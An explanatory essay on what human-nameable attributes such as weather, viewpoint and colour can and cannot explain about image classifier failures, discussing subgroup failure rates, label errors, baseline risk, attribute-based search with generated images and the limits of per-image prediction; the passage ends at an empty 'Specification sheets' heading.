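# What input attributes can and cannot explain about image classifier failures

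## Attributes, subgroups and failures

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Its errors often cluster, and testers often describe the clusters in ordinary words, such as errors at night, in fog, or on things seen from behind. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) tested a dog classifier on computer-generated pictures, using 50 for each set of conditions. The classifier was right on 49 pictures (98%) of white dogs seen from the side on a sunny beach by day, and on 33 (66%) of blue dogs seen from the rear in foggy mountains at night.

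All five conditions changed together between the two sets, so we can't tell from the two numbers which of them caused the failures, or whether a particular blue dog would have been misclassified in any light. Le Coz and colleagues write that "classifier failures can be explained from the attributes", which is about as strong as saying that the classifier fails on the second set because of the conditions. We need a few definitions to work out what "because" might mean here.

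### What counts as a failure

A classifier turns the pixels of an image into a probability for each label on its list and predicts the label with the highest probability. The dog classifier started as a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, 119 of which are dog breeds. Le Coz and colleagues added up the probabilities of the breeds to get "dog" and the rest to get "not dog". Suppose the network gives 0.30 to beagle, 0.25 to basset and 0.45 to wild boar. Its prediction is "wild boar" among the 1,000 categories but "dog", at 0.55, in the two-way task, so the same output can be wrong for one task and right for the other.

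A failure is an image for which the classifier's answer differs from the recorded label, but that label is often wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet photographs that researchers use for testing. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one category, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. With the new labels, which accept any of the objects present, the accuracy of the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a classifier with conventional ImageNet training, stayed at 91%.

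Wrong labels are especially common among the images that classifiers most consistently get wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined the 1,892 test images that all 66 classifiers misclassified. Among those with a settled relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole test set. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object.

Label errors can distort comparisons between conditions because they may be more common in one condition than another. Suppose a classifier recognises the object in 90% of images both by day and by night, but 5% of the daytime labels and 20% of the night-time labels are wrong because the night-time images were harder to annotate. Ignoring wrong answers that happen to match wrong labels, the classifier scores 85.5% by day and 72% by night. Its recorded failure rate nearly doubles at night even though it recognises objects equally well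 in both conditions.

### How attributes make subgroups

An attribute is a property of an image that a person can name, such as rain, a rear view or a beach background. A subgroup is all the images that share a given combination of attribute values (other papers say "subdomain", "slice" or "blindspot"), and its failure rate is the share of those images that the classifier gets wrong. The dog pictures had four kinds of weather, seven locations, two times of day, eight colours and three viewpoints:

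4 × 7 × 2 × 8 × 3 = 1,344 combinations

Removing impossible combinations, such as sunshine at night or snow indoors, leaves 1,032. A sixth attribute with ten values could raise that number above 10,000. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) also used five attributes, for pictures of minivans, and had 18,720 subgroups. They tested 1,230 of these, chosen so that every combination of values for any three attributes appeared at least once.

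There are too few real photographs to fill this many subgroups. ImageNet's test set has 50 photographs per category, or 5,950 for the 119 breeds. Spread evenly over 1,032 subgroups, that would be fewer than six each, and the actual distribution is uneven because there are probably very few photographs of blue dogs anywhere. This is the main reason both teams generated their images.

Someone has to decide which attributes and values to list. Safety engineers call the result an operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. Metzen and colleagues treat it formally as a set of subgroups fixed in advance, and they want no catastrophic but avoidable failure in any of them, however rare. For a car, *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) lists 232 concepts: 27 for traffic signs, 55 for road markings, 96 for scenery, 12 for weather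 and 42 for "trigger conditions". If each were simply present or absent, there would be about 7 × 10^69 combinations, most of them nonsensical.

A domain of this kind limits both what the makers are responsible for and what the testers examine. The dog classifier's domain includes green dogs but has no attribute for puppies or for dogs behind fences, so a table of its subgroups has no row that could show failures on dogs behind fences.

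### Where the attributes come from

Before anyone can compare subgroups, each image needs its attribute values, and there are four common ways to get them.

People can label attributes by looking at the images, but how well this works depends heavily on the attribute. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two annotators independently marked 40 attributes on 1,000 faces from CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs. They disagreed about eyeglasses on three faces, all with the glasses pushed up onto the head, and about high cheekbones on 512, which is roughly what coin-tossing would give. They reached 95% agreement on only 12 of the 40 attributes. The released data may be wrong even for attributes that people can mark consistently. The annotators seldom disagreed about beards, but an audit found that about 39% of the faces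 CelebA lists as bearded had no beard.

Cameras and record systems also store information alongside the image. This metadata takes no extra work to collect, but it tends to be patchy. In chest X-rays, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, found that one header field gave the projection (the viewpoint) for only 56.5% of 22,274 cases. Relying on the entries that did give one would have meant mistaking a side view for a frontal view in 2.9% of them. Some metadata errors begin at the machine. According to *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research*, hospital staff often pick a preset examination protocol, and the body region recorded with the preset can differ from the one they imaged.

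The attributes of a generated image come from its text prompt, so an image made from the prompt "a rear view of a blue dog" is recorded as a rear view of a blue dog even if the picture doesn't match. Le Coz and colleagues saw wrong viewpoints and unrequested objects, such as umbrellas in the rain. Nearly all their green dogs in the mountains on a rainy night came out as cartoons, but this did not happen when snow replaced rain in the prompt. To catch mismatches, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, and discarded images that fitted another subgroup's prompt better. Metzen and colleagues also used CLIP in a simpler test with 100 kinds of car, and found that about 89% of images matched the requested subgroup.

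Generators have improved since then, but the check is still necessary. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested four commercial systems on 48 prompts, and they scored between 63 and 85 out of 100. They lost points for errors such as missing objects and wrong counts. These prompts were the hardest of about 7,000, so the systems should do better on a one-line request for a dog on a beach.

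The newest source of attributes is a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, which can tag thousands of photographs without an annotator. It is reliable for some attributes and poor for others. On 7,450 frames in the driving dataset *AnchorReasoning* (2026), tags from an open model with 8 billion parameters matched human labels 100% of the time for day or night, 83.57% for weather and 82.32% for road structure. A typical error is reporting attributes that are absent. In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) asked three small open models about colours that the objects did not have, and the models answered "yes" in 32–47% of cases. For absent materials, they did so in 16–26% of cases. Larger models may well do better. Some of the apparent errors were also mistakes by the human annotators, as 18 of 20 objects that one model had supposedly mistaken for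 steel did look metallic.

An error rate of 16% in the weather tags may sound tolerable, but for a rare condition it is ruinous. Take 1,000 images, 50 of them with rain, and a classifier that fails on 30% of the rainy images and 10% of the dry ones. If 16% of the tags are wrong in each direction, the tagger marks 42 of the rainy images as rain, together with 152 dry ones. The failure rate among images with a rain tag is then about 14%, and among the others about 10%. A gap of 20 points has shrunk to 4. (This assumes that the tagger's errors have nothing to do with the classifier's. If both struggle with the same murky pictures, the gap could move either way.)

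### Systematic error

The simplest way to define a systematic error is to compare two failure rates. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an "error attribute" as one where, within a class, the classifier fails far more often on images with the attribute than on images without it. How large the difference must be remains open. Volkov and colleagues marked ImageNet objects that appear only as a toy, drawing or other rendition. Over all classes combined, the classifier EfficientNetV2 fails on 21% of these images and on 11% of images with none of the marked attributes. For EVA-02 the rates are 13% and 9%, and it is debatable whether that difference is large enough to count as a systematic error.

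For a failure to count as systematic, people must also be able to describe the group. Scattered, unrelated mistakes do not qualify, and Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh explicitly set these aside in *Towards Transparent Systems* when they wrote "specification sheets" of the conditions in which a vision system fails.

Comparing raw rates has a more basic problem, which is that some images are impossible to classify. Metzen and colleagues therefore subtract the part of the risk that no classifier could avoid:

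R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z)

Let z be a subgroup. R_f(z) is the risk of the classifier f on z, which is its average loss over the subgroup's images. The loss measures how bad an answer is. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the failure rate. R_B(z) is the baseline risk, which is the risk of an ideal classifier that used the true probability of every label given the image. Metzen and colleagues rank the subgroups by R_f(z) − R_B(z) and count those at the top as systematic errors if their risk is high enough.

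Subtracting the baseline risk from the failure rate can change which subgroup looks worse. Suppose a camera watches an unlit yard, and a dog appears in half of its frames. If 40% of the frames are too dark for anyone to label, even the best possible guess is wrong on half of those. If the rest are clear, the baseline risk is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. A classifier that fails on 23% of the yard's frames is therefore only 3 percentage points worse than the ideal. Suppose the same classifier fails on 15% of rear views in daylight, where the baseline is close to zero. The yard has the higher failure rate, but the rear views exceed their baseline by about five times as much. More training might fix the rear-view failures, while the yard needs better lighting.

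Nobody can compute the baseline directly, because that would require the true probabilities. Metzen and colleagues instead choose subgroups whose images should clearly belong to one class, and treat the baseline as negligible. This assumption can be partly checked, because no classifier can do better than the baseline, so the error rate of the best available classifier is an upper bound on it. One of their subgroups is the rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. An older network, VGG16, classified 25% of these images as snowplows, but a newer one, ConvNeXt-B, did so for only 1%, so few of the images can be truly ambiguous between the two classes. The assumption fails when the generator draws something other than a minivan. A classifier that doesn't label the image a minivan is then correct, but its answer is still counted as a failure. Metzen and colleagues concede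 that there is no reliable way to find these cases without a person looking at the images.

In medical images the baseline may be substantial. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained networks of five designs to diagnose skin lesions and selected 190 images that all of them misdiagnosed. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed these images and 80 that all the networks had diagnosed correctly. Agreement between the dermatologists' diagnoses and the recorded ones, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.61 on the images the networks got right and 0.08 on those they got wrong.

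Cino and colleagues name image quality as a primary driver, which looks too strong given their own data. The dermatologists found only 18 of the 270 images too blurred or poor to diagnose easily. Even if all 18 were among the difficult images, they would make up less than a tenth of them. Wrong labels, or lesions that really do look alike, could produce the same collapse. The experts' failure is a good reason not to assume a baseline of zero, though it doesn't prove that the information is missing from the pixels.

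### Five claims

"The classifier fails because of the conditions" can now be split into five separate claims, which people often make in one breath.

1. Failure rates differ: the classifier gets a larger share of images wrong in some subgroups than in others.
2. Single failures are predictable: someone who knows an image's attributes, but has not seen the image, can tell whether the classifier will get that image wrong.
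3. The attribute is a cause: changing it while holding the rest of the image fixed would change how often the classifier fails.
4. The list is complete: nothing outside the recorded attributes makes the classifier fail.
5. The mechanism is revealed: the attributes show how the classifier gets from the pixels to the wrong answer.

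## Predicting failure rates from weather, location and viewpoint

A table of failure rates can show that some subgroups are harder than others, but it does not establish that attributes predict the failure rate of an untested subgroup. Le Coz and colleagues tried to show this with their dog classifier. Generating test pictures is slow, so they wanted to find the worst subgroups without generating pictures for all 1,032.

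### The dog experiment

The classifier was a ViT-B/16, a network that splits an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and processes them together. It was more than 99% accurate at telling dogs from other things on ImageNet's validation photographs, so ordinary pictures produced hardly any failures to study.

The team generated the test images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model with freely available weights. Every prompt named a viewpoint, colour, location, time and weather in the same sentence pattern. The paper lists "cloudy" among the four kinds of weather, but the prompts and results have "foggy". The team used CLIP to discard images that fitted another prompt better, so it sometimes had to generate hundreds for one subgroup to keep 50. The full set of 51,600 took about 200 hours on one graphics processor, or 12 minutes per subgroup.

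The researchers measured accuracy on every subgroup only to have a reference. They could then simulate different search methods by looking up accuracies in a table, and see which low-accuracy subgroups each method missed.

A search repeats three steps: generate pictures for one subgroup, measure the classifier's accuracy on them, and use all the results so far to select the next subgroup. For the selection, the team's preferred method fits an attribute model, which predicts accuracy without seeing any picture. Its input is a row of 24 zeros and ones, one for each attribute value (4 + 7 + 2 + 8 + 3), with ones for the five values that apply. Statisticians call this one-hot encoding. The predicted accuracy of a subgroup s is a baseline plus a fixed amount for each of its values:

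â(s) = b + w₁x₁(s) + … + w₂₄x₂₄(s)

Here b is the baseline, x_j(s) is 1 if the subgroup has value j and 0 if not, and w_j is the amount value j adds or subtracts. Suppose b is 0.88 and the weights are −0.08 for blue, −0.06 for a rear view, −0.03 for night, −0.03 for fog and −0.02 for mountains. The prediction for a blue dog seen from the rear in foggy mountains at night is then 0.66.

Lasso, the fitting method, chooses the weights that minimise

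(average squared error of the predictions) + λ × (|w₁| + … + |w₂₄|)

where λ sets how heavily large weights count against the fit. The penalty makes many weights exactly zero. That helps at the start, when the model has 24 weights to fit and only ten randomly chosen subgroups to learn from. Le Coz and colleagues also tried ordinary linear regression, random forests and support vector regression. They settled on Lasso because it ranked subgroups best when results were few.

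They describe the search as Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for minimizing or maximizing something that takes a lot of work to measure. Such methods usually predict a range of plausible values for each untested option. A common rule, expected improvement, then picks the option with the largest average improvement over the best result so far, counting worse results as zero. Suppose the lowest accuracy found so far is 0.68. One untested subgroup has a predicted accuracy of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another has 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected improvement is about 0.0001 for the first and 0.014 for the second. The rule picks the second because its accuracy could easily turn out much lower than predicted.

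A Lasso model predicts a single number with no range around it. The team's selection rule is inspired by expected improvement, but without a range it simply picks the subgroup with the lowest prediction, which here is 0.70. Apart from the ten random subgroups at the start, the search therefore tests only subgroups where the model already predicts poor performance.

The team compared this search with random choice, combinatorial testing and a genetic algorithm. Combinatorial testing, which Metzen and colleagues had used the year before, chooses the subgroups in advance so that every pair of attribute values (or every triple, and so on) appears at least once. The genetic algorithm maintains a population of 20 subgroups. It keeps those with the lowest accuracy, recombines their attribute values into new subgroups, and occasionally changes a value at random.

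Averaged over ten runs, combinatorial testing was not much better than random choice. The genetic algorithm did far better, and the Lasso search did better still. The paper gives two figures for how many subgroups the Lasso search tested before it found all of the worst 10%, which is 103 subgroups. The figure is about 413 (40% of all subgroups) in the main text and about 300 (29%) in a figure caption. Both are far below the 1,023 that random choice needs on average, while a perfect search would need 103. The Lasso search took 83 or 60 hours of computing time, depending on which figure is right, instead of 200.

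The comparison is a little unfair to combinatorial testing, which is designed to cover every small combination of attributes, not to adapt to results as they come in. A caption also mistakenly lists 61 subgroups for testing all triples. Location, colour and weather alone form about 200 triples, and each subgroup contains only one of them, so 61 subgroups are too few. Covering all pairs takes at least 56 subgroups (seven locations times eight colours), so the 61 were probably a test of pairs.

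### From a fast search to an explanation

Le Coz and colleagues' search finds the worst subgroups early, so they conclude that accuracy can be "precisely inferred" from the attributes. From this they conclude that the attributes explain the failures and give insight into how the classifier decides.

The speed shows that bad subgroups resemble one another. If low accuracies were scattered at random over the 1,032 subgroups, no attribute-based search could beat random choice. But a search can be fast without predicting accuracy precisely. The genetic algorithm makes no predictions and still did well, presumably because recombining two bad subgroups tends to produce another bad one.

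A direct check of the models' predictions with Spearman's rank correlation gives better evidence. This measure compares the order of the predicted accuracies with the order of the measured ones and equals 1 when they agree. Lasso, linear regression and random forests all did well on it. But the predictions can be far off even when their order is perfect. If the true accuracies of three subgroups are 0.95, 0.70 and 0.30 and a model predicts 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the correlation is 1 although the last prediction is 50 percentage points too high. The order is enough for a search, but an engineer deciding whether a subgroup fails too often for use on the road needs the accuracy itself, and the team reports no average error for its predictions.

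The measured accuracies are uncertain. With n pictures and an accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the blue dogs that is √(0.66 × 0.34/50), or about 0.07, so the true accuracy could plausibly lie between 0.53 and 0.79. With 200 pictures the standard error would be about 0.03. Some of the 103 worst subgroups are probably on the list by chance, and a new batch of pictures would produce a somewhat different list.

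This uncertainty partly supports the team's claim. No attribute model can predict bad luck, so if the search found even the unlucky subgroups within 300 or 413 tests, attributes must explain a good part of the real differences. But the uncertainty also makes the word "precisely" hard to justify, because nobody can confirm a prediction to within 2 points using measurements that are typically off by several.

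The predictions were also easy ones. A subgroup has up to 19 neighbours that differ from it in just one attribute (three other kinds of weather, six locations, one time of day, seven colours and two viewpoints). If 300 tests were spread evenly over the table, five or six of those neighbours would already have results. Predicting the accuracy for blue dogs in rainy mountains from the results for blue dogs in snowy mountains and grey dogs in rainy ones means filling a gap in the table. The model has no basis for a prediction about a pink dog or a dog in a car, because it has no column for that colour or location. The team also concedes that a search of this kind could miss a subgroup that is hard for reasons it shares with no other.

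Even if we knew a subgroup's exact accuracy, we still wouldn't know which of its pictures the classifier gets wrong. At an accuracy of 0.66, for example, it classifies 33 of 50 pictures correctly and 17 incorrectly, although all 50 have the same five attributes.

However, the design has the advantage of balancing its attributes, which collections of photographs seldom do. Most photographs of dogs on beaches show sunshine, so an apparent difference between beaches and cities might be due to the weather. In the generated set, every colour appears equally often with every viewpoint in every scene. A comparison of blue and white dogs therefore uses 6,450 pictures of each, with the same requested scenes and viewpoints.

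The attributes are not quite fully crossed. Removing sunny nights, and all rain, snow and fog indoors, leaves exactly 1,032 subgroups, so presumably every indoor picture shows a sunny day and no night picture has sun. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of sunny pictures and 85% of all others, whatever the time of day. Seven of the 25 daytime scenes are sunny, so its average accuracy is 87.8% by day and 85% by night. The classifier then looks slightly worse at night although darkness has no effect. A model that includes both weather and time of day can mostly separate their effects, but the team's plots of "the impact of each attribute individually" can't, because they show only simple averages for each attribute value.

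### Combinations that fail when their parts do not

The Lasso model adds up separate effects, so it predicts that fog raises the failure rate by the same number of points in a side view as in a rear view. Suppose that fog and rear views have no effect separately but raise the failure rate by 40 points together. The table shows the best-fitting additive model for this case, without the penalty on large weights.

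| Condition | True accuracy | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Side view, clear | 95% | 105% |
| Side view, fog | 95% | 85% |
| Rear view, clear | 95% | 85% |
| Rear view, fog | 55% | 65% |

The model ranks the foggy rear view last, so a search that follows its ranking will find the failures. But it explains them wrongly, because it attributes a 20-point drop in accuracy to fog and another to rear views, when neither lowers accuracy alone. It also predicts an impossible accuracy of 105%. An attribute model can therefore pass the test that Le Coz and colleagues set and still misdescribe what makes the classifier fail.

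Representing such cases would require a weight for every pair of values. The dog experiment has 217 pairs, a few of them impossible, in addition to the 24 single values. Estimating 241 weights from 300 noisy accuracies would be hard, and adding triples would make it harder. Interactions may matter little for these dogs, since a random forest, which can represent them, ranked the subgroups about as well as Lasso did. This evidence is weak, because a forest trained on little data can also miss interactions.

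These attributes matter a great deal for minivans. PromptAttack, a method by Metzen and colleagues, takes a list of subgroups from combinatorial testing, generates 16 pictures for each, and ranks the subgroups by the median probability that the classifier gives to the right class, or to a particular wrong class. Using the median keeps a few badly generated pictures from determining the ranking. The results for one subgroup don't affect which subgroup is tested next. Covering every triple of minivan values takes at least 1,170 subgroups (13 colours × 15 backgrounds × 6 kinds of weather), so their list of 1,230 was close to the shortest possible.

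The orange minivan in the snowy forest came from this search. A ViT-B/16, the same design as the dog classifier, classified 300 of 1,000 images from that prompt as snowplows. When the team changed only one attribute of a neutral prompt at a time, the classifier still predicted "minivan". An analysis of variance also showed that it took at least three attributes together to account for most of the variation in the snowplow probability. The team suggests that snowy forests appear more often behind snowplows, that snowplows are more often orange, and that a rear view hides the place where the plow would be.

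An additive model would give a search little guidance here, because each change looks harmless on its own. Combinatorial testing of triples does better because it is certain to include any three values that cause an error together, though the other two values in that subgroup might prevent the error. If an error needs all five values, the chance of including that combination is only 1,230 in 18,720, or about 7%.

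The dog task may hide such effects because mistaking one breed for another doesn't count as an error, whereas the classifier has to distinguish a minivan from several similar vehicles.

Interactions can also hide a fault that a researcher has introduced deliberately. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, trained a network to recognise simple shapes using pictures in which each shape appeared only at its own horizontal positions, so the network could use position as a shortcut. To find the fault, Sarkar computed an F-statistic for each attribute, which divides the variation in the network's loss between the attribute's values by the variation within them. Position scored 2.1, which was statistically significant, but scale, which Sarkar had left alone, scored 5.8. This is probably because position misleads the network only when a shape appears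 where another shape usually does, so no position is much worse than another when averaged over all shapes. Sarkar acknowledges that scoring one attribute at a time may be inadequate where interactions are strong.

Metzen and colleagues also planted errors to check that PromptAttack could find them. They used CLIP to build a classifier for cars and trucks from a short description of each. They then added descriptions such as a red car, a car in a forest and a van, and rigged the classifier so that a car matching all of them was likely to be labelled a truck. They did this for 20 of 100 combinations of colour, background and car type, and checked where PromptAttack ranked the rigged subgroup. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and at least 16 pictures per subgroup, the ranking was close to perfect. Using only five refinement steps made the pictures cruder but the ranking only slightly worse.

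This shows that PromptAttack can find an error that the attributes describe. The planted errors were designed to follow the attributes, so we can't use them to estimate how many of a classifier's natural errors also follow the attributes.

### When the picture is at fault

When test images are generated, the image generator can fail as well as the classifier. If Stable Diffusion draws blue dogs badly, the classifier will score badly on them, and an attribute model will predict this very well. The accuracies in the table therefore depend on both the generator and the classifier.

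The CLIP filter in the dog experiment does not fully separate classifier errors from pictures that lack a recognisable dog. All 1,032 prompts that CLIP compared describe a dog, so a picture of a foggy blue mountainside with no recognisable dog could still fit its own prompt best and pass. The filter tests for weather and colour but not for the presence of a dog. Le Coz and colleagues judge the pictures close enough to real dogs for a benchmark and show some clear dogs that the classifier missed, but they do not report what share of the failures involved clear dogs.

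The choice of generator adds to the doubt. In the test with planted errors, Stable Diffusion 1.5 greatly outperformed versions 2 and 2.1. Metzen and colleagues say this is because the newer versions let a car's colour leak into the background or coloured only part of the car. The dog experiment used version 2.1 and had colour as one of its five attributes, so it may have had the same problem, although CLIP may have removed the images with the worst colour errors.

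Objects that the prompt didn't request are harder to filter out. The generator added umbrellas to rainy scenes and sunglasses to beach scenes. A picture of a dog under an umbrella on a rainy day matches its prompt, but if accuracy falls in the rain, the umbrella may be the cause. The crossed design makes the requested attributes independent of one another, but it doesn't control what the generator adds to each.

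Sarkar used a program that draws coloured shapes to show how such a fault can make one attribute's effect look like another's. In the correct version, each attribute varied independently, and the F-statistic was 11.4 for size and 2.4 for drawing style. In a deliberately faulty version, changing the style also changed the shape's size: a rough style enlarged it by 30% and a sketchy one shrank it by 21%. The F-statistic was then 7.1 for style and 3.6 for size. Someone who had only the faulty version would have concluded that the network was sensitive mainly to style.

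The prompt for a subgroup sometimes doesn't describe its pictures. For three of the five classifiers that Metzen and colleagues tested, the worst minivan subgroup was meant to show a front view "in front of sunny people", but many of its pictures contain no people. Prompts for lightning mostly produced well-lit scenes, and prompts for rear views of the orange minivan produced a mixture of rear and side views. In a test on pictures of people, one network scored "ape" above "human" for up to 25% of the pictures of old African men with long hair. That would be a very serious failure in use, but the generator had repeatedly produced much the same man, and the team thinks the error affects a narrower group than the prompt describes.

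One way to check whether the image generator caused the errors is to run a second classifier on the same pictures, as with ConvNeXt-B and the orange minivans. Testing on real photographs is a stronger check, when they are available. Metzen and colleagues picked the 16 photographs from a very large web collection that best matched the orange-minivan prompt. VGG16 and ResNet50 each classified eight of them as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B classified six as snowplows.

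The weakness also appears in real photographs, but the failure rates differ. ConvNeXt-B failed in this way on 1% of the generated minivans and on 6 of the 16 real ones (38%). So small a sample gives only a rough estimate, but a true rate of 1% would almost never produce six failures. Generated pictures can evidently make a classifier look better than it is, as well as worse.

*SABRE* (2026), a set of generated stress tests for vision-language models, includes 20 control cases made from real images. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 30% of the real-image cases right and 26% of the generated ones. With only 20 real-image cases, the standard error is about 10 points, so the similar rates don't rule out a sizeable difference.

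Generated pictures also differ from photographs in ways no one would notice by looking. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 can learn to tell which generator made an image. It was still right 99.43% of the time after the researchers cut each image into small squares and shuffled the squares, and 98.94% of the time on images from an unfamiliar set of prompts. Each generator therefore leaves some signature in its images, and a classifier under test might react to it. This doesn't change the ranking of subgroups if it shifts all their accuracies equally, but it makes the ranking less reliable if the effect varies with the attributes, as it could with the dogs that turned into cartoons in the rain but not in the snow.

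Testers could find such combinations beforehand by testing the generator. *FailureAtlas* (2025) describes such a search for two versions of Stable Diffusion. The search space contains about 7.4 million combinations of an object with up to two attributes, and a vision-language model judges 25 pictures for each combination tested.

### Newer generators and real roads

Stable Diffusion 2.1 dates from 2022, and the accuracies in the dog experiment are now out of date. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025) compares it with a newer model, FLUX.1, which produced good driving scenes with specified weather and lighting and could handle unusual requests such as an upside-down crashed car. The comparison uses example pictures and does not measure error rates. For the selection step, *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) replaces the fixed list of subgroups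 with an AI agent that writes its own prompts, edits one aspect of an image at a time and compares the classifier's confidence scores.

In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran a close counterpart to the dog experiment on vehicles seen from the air, using a newer generator, Google's Imagen 3. They made 5,453 pictures covering 304 combinations of scene, season and weather. A vision-language model labelled the attributes in each finished picture, so pictures that didn't match their prompts stayed in the set with new labels. The team tested detectors, which have to locate each vehicle as well as recognise it. They trained three designs on each of three collections of real aerial photographs, which gave nine detectors, and scored them by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more vehicles with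 fewer false alarms.

Urban scenes scored more than a point below the overall result for all nine detectors, industrial scenes for seven and desert scenes for two. These results are far more consistent than those for minivans, where the worst subgroups differed between classifiers. This may be partly because "urban" is a single broad attribute with hundreds of pictures, while each minivan subgroup combined five values and had 16 pictures. Panev and colleagues had only about 18 pictures per combination and looked mainly at one attribute, scene type, so their work does not test whether attributes predict results for untested combinations.

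They tested whether the weaknesses were worth acting on by adding real photographs of the weak scene types to the training data. The overall score rose clearly in eight of nine cases, by up to 13.4 points. Real photographs would hardly have helped so much if the detectors had failed only because of quirks in Imagen 3's pictures. But these scores again come from generated pictures, so the gain on real ones could be smaller.

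Faulty pictures also occurred with Imagen 3. The team edited some of its pictures to balance the attributes. This worked for scenes and seasons, but the imbalance in weather almost doubled. The team suspects that the generator can't produce certain combinations of attributes. Some sunny scenes stayed sunny after a request for clouds, and one request to change the weather also replaced the cars.

Driving simulators give full control over the weather without a text prompt. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a run in the simulator CARLA with heavy rain and a partly hidden obstacle. At a stopping distance of 25.55 metres, the perception system's confidence was about 0.05, below the 0.75 required to count as safe. A single run can't show how much the rain, the obstructed view and their combination each contributed to the low confidence.

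Nobody can collect real road images for every subgroup, but testers can still look for subgroups where a model performs poorly, using attributes they chose in advance. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) did this for pedestrians in several driving and railway datasets. CLIP tagged each pedestrian's age, gender, skin colour and clothing colour, and some of the data included labels for how much of the person was hidden. The search considered up to two attributes at a time.

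For a Faster R-CNN detector on American street scenes, one weak subgroup made up 14% of the pedestrians and had an estimated failure rate of 22%, against about 6% overall. For another network on German street scenes, a subgroup with 9% of the pedestrians had a failure rate of 10.5%, against 1.5% overall. Large differences between subgroups therefore occur in real pictures as well as generated ones. Hidden bodies, skin colour and clothing colour appeared repeatedly in the descriptions of the weak subgroups. The attributes did not include weather or location, so these results cannot show how either affects failure. The team removed pedestrians who appeared very small, because size is so closely tied to failure that it could have hidden the effects of the other attributes.

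The failure rates are estimates because CLIP's tags are often wrong. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this with a formula that takes the failure rates of tagged and untagged images and works back to the true rate for the attribute:

true rate = (e_T × q_N − e_N × (1 − q_T)) / (q_T + q_N − 1)

Here e_T and e_N are the failure rates among images with and without the tag, q_T is the share of tagged images that really have the attribute, and q_N is the share of untagged images that really lack it. In the earlier example of rare rain, only 42 of the 194 images with a rain tag were rainy, so q_T is 0.216. Of the 806 images without the tag, 798 were dry, so q_N is 0.990. The observed failure rates were 14.3% and 10.2%, and the formula returns the true rate for rain, 30%. To use the formula, the team estimated how reliable the tags were by having people check 60 images for each attribute value.

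The formula assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to CLIP's, but the team found that this is not always true. They checked the formula's results on the CelebA faces, which have human labels. The classifier, again a ViT-B/16, had to recognise a person and failed on fewer than 6% of all the faces. For women in hats, the tags gave a failure rate of 38%, the correction raised it to 61%, and the human labels gave 69%. For beardless people in hats, the corrected rate was too high, at 69% compared with 51% from the human labels. The classifier often predicted "artifact", probably because of the hats.

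## Predicting which single images will fail

An engineer who wants a car to ignore unreliable camera frames needs to predict, for each frame, whether the classifier will fail. A subgroup's failure rate is enough to predict this only if it is close to 0% or 100%.

### What fog explains and what it leaves open

Suppose a team tests a classifier on 500 clear and 500 foggy images. It fails on 2% of the clear images (10) and 34% of the foggy ones (170). Foggy images make up 94% of the 180 failures, but the classifier is still right on the other 330 foggy images (66%), so knowing that an image is foggy isn't enough to predict that it will fail.

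Predicting failure for every foggy image and success for the rest therefore raises 330 false alarms and misses 10 failures, for a total of 340 wrong predictions, compared with only 180 if we predict success for every image. As long as no subgroup's failure rate exceeds 50%, success is the best prediction for every image, so knowing the attributes doesn't change any predictions.

Fog does better if we allow predictions that are probabilities. Record each failure as 1 and each success as 0. The mean is 0.18, and the variance is

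0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476

Replacing each image's result with the failure rate of its subgroup, 0.02 or 0.34, gives values with a variance of 0.16², or 0.0256, because both rates lie 0.16 from the mean. Fog therefore explains 0.0256 / 0.1476, or about 17%, of the variance in individual errors. The other 83% comes from differences among the foggy images and among the clear ones. But fog explains all of the difference between the two subgroups' failure rates. The dog-classifier experiment provided this second kind of evidence, because its attribute model predicted the accuracy of whole subgroups.

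Finer attributes can help. If half of the foggy images have thick fog and fail 60% of the time, and the other half have thin fog and fail 8% of the time, the three-way split explains about 40% of the variance. It also changes the best guess for images with thick fog from success to failure.

Even the cruder split can be useful for decisions. If a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good (0.66 / 0.34 = 1.9), it is better to ignore the classifier whenever there is fog, even though this discards 330 right answers.

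### Specification sheets

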